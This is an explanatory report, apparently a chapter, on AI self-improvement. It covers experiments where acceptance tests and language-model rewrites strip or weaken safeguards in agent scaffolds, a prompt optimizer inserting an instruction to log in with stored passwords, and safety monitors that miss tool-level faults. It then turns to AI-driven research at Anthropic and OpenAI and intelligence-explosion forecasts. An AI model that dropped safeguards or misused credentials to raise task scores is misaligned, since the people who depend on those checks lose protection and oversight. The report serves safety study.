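A significance test does not protect safeguards that reduce task performance. In a second simulation, an agent cleared old entries from a computer system, and one of its safeguards was to ask the owner before deleting anything. The agent had only three steps per task, and the safeguards used them up. It completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Removing the safeguards was therefore a real improvement by the only measure that counted, and 7 of 12 runs with the significance test lost protection.

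A larger test makes this worse. The chance that a deletion passes is roughly:

Φ(g√n/σ − 1.645)

In this formula, g is the real gain in task success, n is the number of tasks, σ is how much the difference between the two versions varies from task to task, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the gain is 10 points and σ is 0.4, both invented numbers, the deletion passes 30% of the time with 20 tasks, 47% with 40, and 86% with 120. More data, which normally makes a test more trustworthy, here makes it better at finding safeguards that slightly lower task success. In the experiment, with a safeguard that lowered task success by 15 points, all six runs with 20-task batches stayed protected and all six with 40-task batches lost protection.

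All but 18 of the study's 411 runs forced deletions in this way, so they measure how acceptance tests respond to a deletion, not how often an agent would propose one. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the scaffold freely. It rarely deleted a safeguard but weakened some. One rewrite told the agent to check the account after logging in only if it was unsure who owned a note, which helps little if the agent has not noticed the problem. When each rule was the only safeguard, the original allowed misuse in 38% of trap tasks and the rewritten one in 63%.

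So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, three times without altering it. GEPA kept every credential rule word for word, but in two runs it turned the template for notes into an instruction to log in with the stored password. The agent still behaved safely with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, it misused passwords in two of 40 trials with one of these templates and five of 40 with the other. These numbers are small, but they show that a scaffold can become less safe while its safety rules stay intact.

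Some written safeguards may not matter for strong models. When So and colleagues deleted a simulated shop assistant's rule to ask for confirmation, DeepSeek still asked before each of the 136 changes it made.

### The odds over many updates

A small chance of losing a safeguard adds up. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of dropping a safeguard that the score does not measure. The safeguard survives one update with probability 0.98, and 50 updates with probability:

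0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each update independently has a 2% chance of removing a safeguard, the safeguard's chance of surviving falls to about 50% after 34 updates and 36% after 50. For a 90% chance of surviving all 50, the risk per update would have to be about 0.2%.

The calculation assumes that updates are independent and that nothing restores a lost safeguard. The second assumption affects the result more. If each update also had a 10% chance of restoring the safeguard, it would be in place about 83% of the time after 50 updates. In a comparable example without independence, where half of all systems never lose the safeguard and the other half have a 4% risk at each update, the average survival rate after 50 updates is 56%. Developers can also control restoration by checking for the safeguard regularly and putting it back if it is missing.

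Backup safeguards keep the risk of losing all protection low at first, but it grows faster later. If a system has two safeguards, either of which would be enough, and each has a 2% risk of being lost per update, the chance of having lost both is under 1% after five updates and 40% after 50. A short trial would therefore make the system look much safer than it is. The same pattern appears in the projection by So and colleagues for their password experiment under the significance test, where the chance of lost protection is 0.3% after 8 rounds, 19% after 64 and 77% after 200. If the risk per round had stayed constant, 0.3% after 8 rounds would have meant only about 2% after 64. The projection assumes that someone proposes a deletion in every round, so real systems would probably lose protection more slowly.

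### Remedies

Attempts to repair safety after self-improvement have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix on each of the three routes for which they had measured safety before and after self-improvement. The first row below shows safe responses for the smaller of the two base models, and the other rows show refusals to write malicious code.

| Remedy | Before self-improvement | After | With the remedy |
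|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training for the changed weights | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Telling the agent to treat memories only as references | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Telling the workflow to consider safety when choosing an attempt | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

A monitor that reads the assistant's written reasoning can catch some of the remaining failures. Das and colleagues built one and tested it on Kimi K2.5. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed rules or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

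Another approach is to supervise the improvement process itself. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a separate language model gave feedback throughout the process in two openly available self-improving systems. This reduced the loss of safety and largely preserved the systems' abilities. The paper also reports that a simpler remedy, adding examples of refusals to an agent's memory, limits the decline but makes the agent refuse too much.

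The most direct remedy is to put the safeguard out of the system's reach, which So and colleagues did by resetting the safety text to its original wording after each rewrite. In four runs where a language model could freely rewrite the rest of the scaffold, average success on ordinary tasks rose from 40% to 72.5%. The misuse rate was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9% with the weaker model. In the file-clearing simulation, locking only the rule to ask the owner kept all six runs protected and lowered task success by about 5 points.

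Locking the text works only if the designers know which text matters. One of the four scaffolds gained a tip, outside the locked section, that discouraged "extra profile/account checks", even though the locked rules still required such checks.

The other remedy that preserved backups was an acceptance test that removes each remaining safeguard in turn and checks that the others still prevent harm. None of its six runs in the password experiment lost protection, and the final scaffolds solved about as many tasks as those from the simple test. But the test checks whether the safeguards work together, not how each is worded, so the language model was able to weaken the password rule in all three runs with free rewriting. The test also reduced task completion where safeguards used up steps. In the file-clearing simulation, it kept three of the four safeguards, and the completion rate was 35 points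 lower than with the simple test, which had deleted nearly all of them.

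## AI doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. At Anthropic, Claude models write most of the code. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mostly because of this help. People still choose the goals and supply most of the original ideas, so this is well short of recursive self-improvement.

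An early example was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Google's Gemini models proposed changes to a program, automatic tests scored each change, and the best versions became the starting point for the next round, much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation used in training Gemini by 23%. Because that operation took up only about 5% of the training time, this shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

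### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports from internal data that by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Much of this work is repair and maintenance. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. On another occasion, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

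Everyday work changes from month to month, so a fixed test is better for comparing models. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

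Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up in real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows very fast progress on a task where people set the goal and a program can measure success.

A model's ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models to propose a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

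These percentages overstate how good the models' judgement is, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Claude's judgement is improving, but in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### The agents that outscored two researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other.

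Anthropic scored the results by how much of a gap they closed:

share of the gap = (result − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half the gap.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, they spent about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' time. But the agents' time cost about $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra hours.

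The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents had hundreds of hours to try ideas against one score, so they may have found methods that work better on the small test models than on the problem in general. A developer that wanted to use safety research done by AI would have to retest the findings on the models it needs to supervise.

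Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish in early 2026, but about a quarter of it by August. People still supervised that quarter, and Claude's share of the important results may be very different from its share of the work.

### How METR measured the speed-up

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how AI doing AI research affects the company's overall pace. METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

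They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of staffing, computing power and spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that they also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic denied a few of their requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

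The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Averaging raw results would not work, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and few models have taken every test. The index instead estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In a simple version of this method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

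expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how sharply the score rises with ability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. If k is 1 and C is two units higher than D, it should score 88%. A few benchmark results are therefore enough to place a model on the same scale as other models.

According to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores over time and fits two straight lines, one for the earlier period and one for the later. The acceleration factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the factor would be 1.9.

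METR estimated that Anthropic has made about two years of progress per year since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards if progress reached that pace. Its own earlier estimate was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

After also weighing the interviews and other internal evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can mark. The models may have improved less at messier work.

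### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Some of the apparent speed-up may come from how people read the graph. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that Ord put the factor at about 1.4 after allowing for this. METR had repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models, and almost every version still gave a factor of around two. Ord raises a different question, whether a jump should count as a trend, which only scores from future models can settle.

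Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with competitors' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had.

OpenAI's data show a similar trend. OpenAI has measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the Epoch index, the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison would understate a recent acceleration.

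The speed-up, if real, may have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not responsible. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR does not think these could explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the present speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so its help alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one.

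Scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI contributing to the rise. But METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weaker evidence of AI's role. Details of which improvements AI had made possible would be better evidence, and those are mostly missing from the public version.

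Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

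Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and only to a small extent by contributing on its own. But METR saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more.

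### Where OpenAI's agents succeed and fail

OpenAI has published more detail about which research tasks its agents can finish. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) also reported that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

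A November update gave success rates for tasks that agents completed unaided. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports. The October rates varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed unaided |
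|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledges that the rise since March could partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers give their agents. For example, if agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, their overall completion rate is 40% when half the tasks are easy. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and three quarters of the tasks they assign are easy, the overall rate rises to 50% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would lower the rate.

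Even unreliable agents can be very useful to people who know when to check their work. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Staff were asked separately what they would give up to keep leading coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its people.

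The ideas behind new models still come mostly from people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

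### The judgement AI still lacks

Researchers at both companies find that agents are weakest at deciding what is worth doing. OpenAI's staff think people are still better at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, ixbt.com reported. Some said the agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", poor work that someone has to check closely before scaling it up, according to Infobae. In June, Anthropic reported large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals in both engineering and research.

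METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic, finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to McCandlish's summary, printed by ETV Bharat. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what coding agents wrote in August 2026, according to the company's September report. That may be partly because researchers choose to do the planning themselves.

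People gave the Claude agents that closed 97% of a research gap both the problem and a score that showed whether each idea had worked. A researcher choosing which problem to study has no such score.

Much of this evidence is opinion, and people may overrate the part of the job they still do. One OpenAI researcher claimed to be better than the agents at picking ideas but had no confidence that this would last. Anthropic says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce good research judgement, but points out that AI once could not explain why a joke is funny and later learned to.

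### How research speeds up without original ideas

AI can greatly speed up research without contributing any ideas, because ideas take up only part of a researcher's time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the size of the effect. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 60% of the work six times as fast and people do the other 40% at their old pace. By Amdahl's law, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 2. If AI did its 60% instantly, the speed-up would still be only 2.5. The law also explains why AlphaEvolve, which improved only about 5% of the training process, had a small effect.

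Faster experiments can also partly replace good judgement. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues were finding promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea has a 5% chance of working, testing two gives about a 10% chance of at least one success, while testing twenty gives about a 64% chance.

Anthropic similarly argues that fundamental new designs arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It argues that AI is already good at most of that cycle.

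Experiments need computing power as well as labour, so a company cannot run an unlimited number of them. People also have to decide which results to believe. As agents take over the easier work, the work left to people becomes a larger share of the total and limits the pace more. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Why code counts and staff surveys mislead

The most striking figures about AI research are mostly about something narrower than progress:

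| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Output with AI, as Anthropic research staff estimated in March 2026 | 4 times |
| Productivity with AI, as Anthropic staff estimated in October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, as METR estimated | about 2 times |

Code is only one part of research, and more of it is not always better. AI may write longer programs than a person would for the same job, and engineers may use it to build tools they would not otherwise have bothered with. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

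It is still possible to learn something from it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, assumed that each line is worth as much as before and applied standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could do. In a simple model of this kind, research output is proportional to:

code^a × (everything else)^(1 − a)

If a is one half and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is fourfold and research doubles. Progress also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers have to share, so neither number is the company's overall speed-up.

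Surveys have a different weakness: people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, but believed it had made them faster. Newer models speed developers up, but METR (2026) can no longer measure the effect reliably this way because some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. The true speed-up was probably larger than the data showed.

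Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) reports a survey in which workers estimated that AI made them 3 times as fast but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Finishing a task in a tenth of the time adds little value if the task was barely worth doing. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

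Anthropic's estimate of 4 came from a poll of 130 employees, and the company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a true factor of 4 would mean that AI helped as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. It calls this very unlikely. The estimate of 12 came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because individual gains can't be taken as the gain for the whole company.

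Sceptics have been wrong too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Rodriguez reports that, after METR's study, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

### Who checks the work

AI is increasingly reviewing this work as well as doing it. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before engineers can merge it. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. At that rate, it is a useful addition to human review but a poor substitute for it. The reviewer may also miss the same kinds of mistakes as the Claude model that wrote the code.

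Human review does not scale as agent labour does. In October 2026, each OpenAI researcher ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent labour per day. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking that work would have less than three minutes for each hour of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents still need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

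The agents' access also makes mistakes more serious than they were in the Darwin Gödel Machine's sandbox. An agent that repairs training jobs needs access to the cluster that runs them, and an agent that writes production code can introduce a fault into the systems that train or monitor the next model. Because they have this access, an inability argument for these agents has to rest on what they are unable to do with it, and their capabilities are changing quickly.

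METR's estimate provides a real acceleration factor for the earlier lead-time calculation, in which a safeguard takes 12 months to build and the dangerous ability is 18 months away at the old pace. At a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the safeguard is ready almost two months before the ability arrives. At 1.9 it is two and a half months late, and at 3, six months late.

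## The forecast that AI progress could run away

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and progress keeps getting faster without new chips. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again. The idea is a modern, quantified form of Good's "intelligence explosion".

AI progress runs away when each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Anthropic's models already improve about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI, but that is not yet a runaway. A useful tool can raise the pace once without continuing to raise it.

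### How progress could feed on itself

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the idea with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers' worth of progress doubles its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two copies need 3 months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four copies need 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling.

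If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Mathematically, if the pattern continued, the number of doublings would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Economists who study innovation express this with a formula:

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

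S is the level of software, which counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research. R is research effort. λ (lambda) sets how much the pace rises when more researchers work at once, and is below 1 if they often duplicate each other's work. β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R, and leaving out a constant, gives:

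growth rate of S ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, and each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41. If β is instead 1.5, r is about 0.67, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.71. In practice, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

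Eth and Davidson worked out what happens if the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The table gives the length of each doubling in days:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |

Even with r at 0.7, where progress fizzles out, software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as leading AI systems were improving in 2025 from better software and more chips combined. But the thirtyfold improvement would start from systems that could already do all the work of AI research.

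### What the estimates rest on

Fully automated research does not exist yet, so nobody can measure its r. Researchers instead compare how quickly software improved in the past with how quickly the number of people working on it grew. For algorithms in general, efficiency rose by about 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7%. This gives an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in that figure.

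They give more weight to image recognition. The research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated an r of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They raised them because the data missed improvements such as better scaffolds and measured only efficiency, not new abilities. Each of these two changes could double r, which gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips had grown during the period the data covered but would be fixed in their scenario. They put the chance of a runaway at 30 to 60%, assuming nobody acted to slow it. The adjustments are large enough to change the forecast from a runaway to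 a fizzle, so the forecast depends on their judgement as well as the data.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance of runaway progress at about 50% if AI improves only software, 75% if it also designs better chips, and 90% if robots also build the chips and their factories. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Factories take years to build, though, so a runaway could start soonest in software.

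Davidson and Eth returned to the question in September 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use newer central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

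4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth at the current pace would take about five weeks.

The evidence for this is thin. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1. The timing also depends on the starting doubling time and on λ. Eth and Davidson cited a doubling time of about eight months for the efficiency of training language models, and starting from that figure would lengthen the 17 months to about 30. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues say that duplicated effort slows progress. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

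Chan and colleagues' estimates imply that OpenAI's chips could run an automated workforce equal to about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times smaller or larger. They estimate that the chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that an AI must produce about 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. The 20 million figure assumes that an AI as good as the best researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson considered a less favourable case, in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until efficiency improved.

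It is even harder to say how far a runaway could go before it reached the limits of what fixed hardware can do. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives a range for those limits, but one of its authors agreed in the discussion under the paper that the range was too narrow. A wider range would make both small and very dramatic explosions more likely.

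### Whether a runaway has begun

AI progress does not seem to be sustaining its own acceleration yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9%.

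This is a rough calculation based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which engineers tend to overestimate. But Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that the effect is growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Why r may be lower than it looks

Ideas get harder to find in almost every field. In farming, drug development and computer chips, steady progress has required more and more researchers. The formula already includes this in β, and the usual reply is that an AI workforce could grow far faster than a human one.

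A better form of the objection is that the data behind r come from years when computing power for AI grew very quickly, so some of the progress credited to clever ideas may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which helps a great deal in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would make fewer discoveries of this kind, and r would be lower.

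Other errors push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's first stage of training. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers, although many mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. Economists have tested the formula only on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether it holds for growth many times faster.

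### Whether research labour can replace computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed in this scenario. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can stand in for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In a simple version where labour L and computing power K matter equally:

research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

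Suppose labour grows a thousandfold and computing power stays the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2, output rises about 270 times. If σ is 0.5, output only doubles. As σ approaches 0, the gain disappears because extra researchers can't produce more without more computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, for leading AI companies. Their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a runaway is plausible. In the other, which accounts for the growing cost of experiments close to the size of the best current systems, σ is about 0, meaning almost no substitution. They had little data, especially on wages and on how much computing power went to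 research.

Eth and Davidson argue that better software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. But if a company uses a tenfold gain in efficiency to build a more ambitious model, and needs proportionally larger experiments to develop it, each experiment will use as much computing power as before.

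The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict results in large systems. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which supports those who expect a runaway. AI researchers could also save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping them as soon as the result is clear, or working on scaffolds and prompts, which need much less of it. However, the value of some ideas becomes clear only at full scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that only more data, most of which the companies hold, will settle the question.

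Training data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. AI research could manage without more text more easily than most fields, because an agent can change training code, run it and immediately see whether the change helped. Biology depends much more on slow physical experiments.

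### How long each generation takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and AI researchers cannot benefit from a better successor until it exists. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the total time for any number of runs is never more than:

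2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 months

If each step takes 75% as long as the one before, the total time approaches eight months. Training time would then delay a runaway without preventing it. Companies could also improve an existing model with a new scaffold or a short round of extra training.

But runs cannot keep getting shorter forever. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that most models treat improvement as continuous, when it really comes in steps. He calls the length of a step the generation time, and proves that ability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has any minimum, even very large gains at each step are not enough.

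No one working on these models seems to expect progress to become literally infinite, so the practical question is how fast it could be if each step takes some minimum time. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and becomes infinite after four years. If no step could take less than a month, the first five doublings would still take just under four years, and later ones would come once a month. Speed would never become infinite, but it would still rise about 4,000-fold a year. Ord's result therefore rules out the most extreme kind of explosion, but not others that people would find almost as hard to follow.

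### Tasks that AI cannot do

A few tasks that only people can do could hold back everything else. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job speeds up by:

1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3

Even if AI did 90% of a job instantly, the whole job would be only ten times as fast. Eth and Davidson observe that people could move to the remaining tasks, so if AI took over 95% of the work, the last 5% would get twenty times as much human effort. That is still within Amdahl's law, which limits the speedup of the whole job to twenty times when 5% is left to people.

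The stronger reply is that the human share of the work would shrink as technology improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many necessary tasks, where doing more of one cannot easily make up for doing too little of another. In the model, each 1% rise in the level of technology shrinks the share that only people can do by μ%. If μ is 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, a fourfold improvement in technology halves that share. Under Amdahl's law, cutting the human share from 10% to 5% raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold.

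Whether AI progress runs away therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite July 2026 work by Davidson and others, which found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate. The main candidate now is choosing which research to do, and it is unclear how long that will stay hard to automate.

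### How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The advances they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

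| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: AI scores 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
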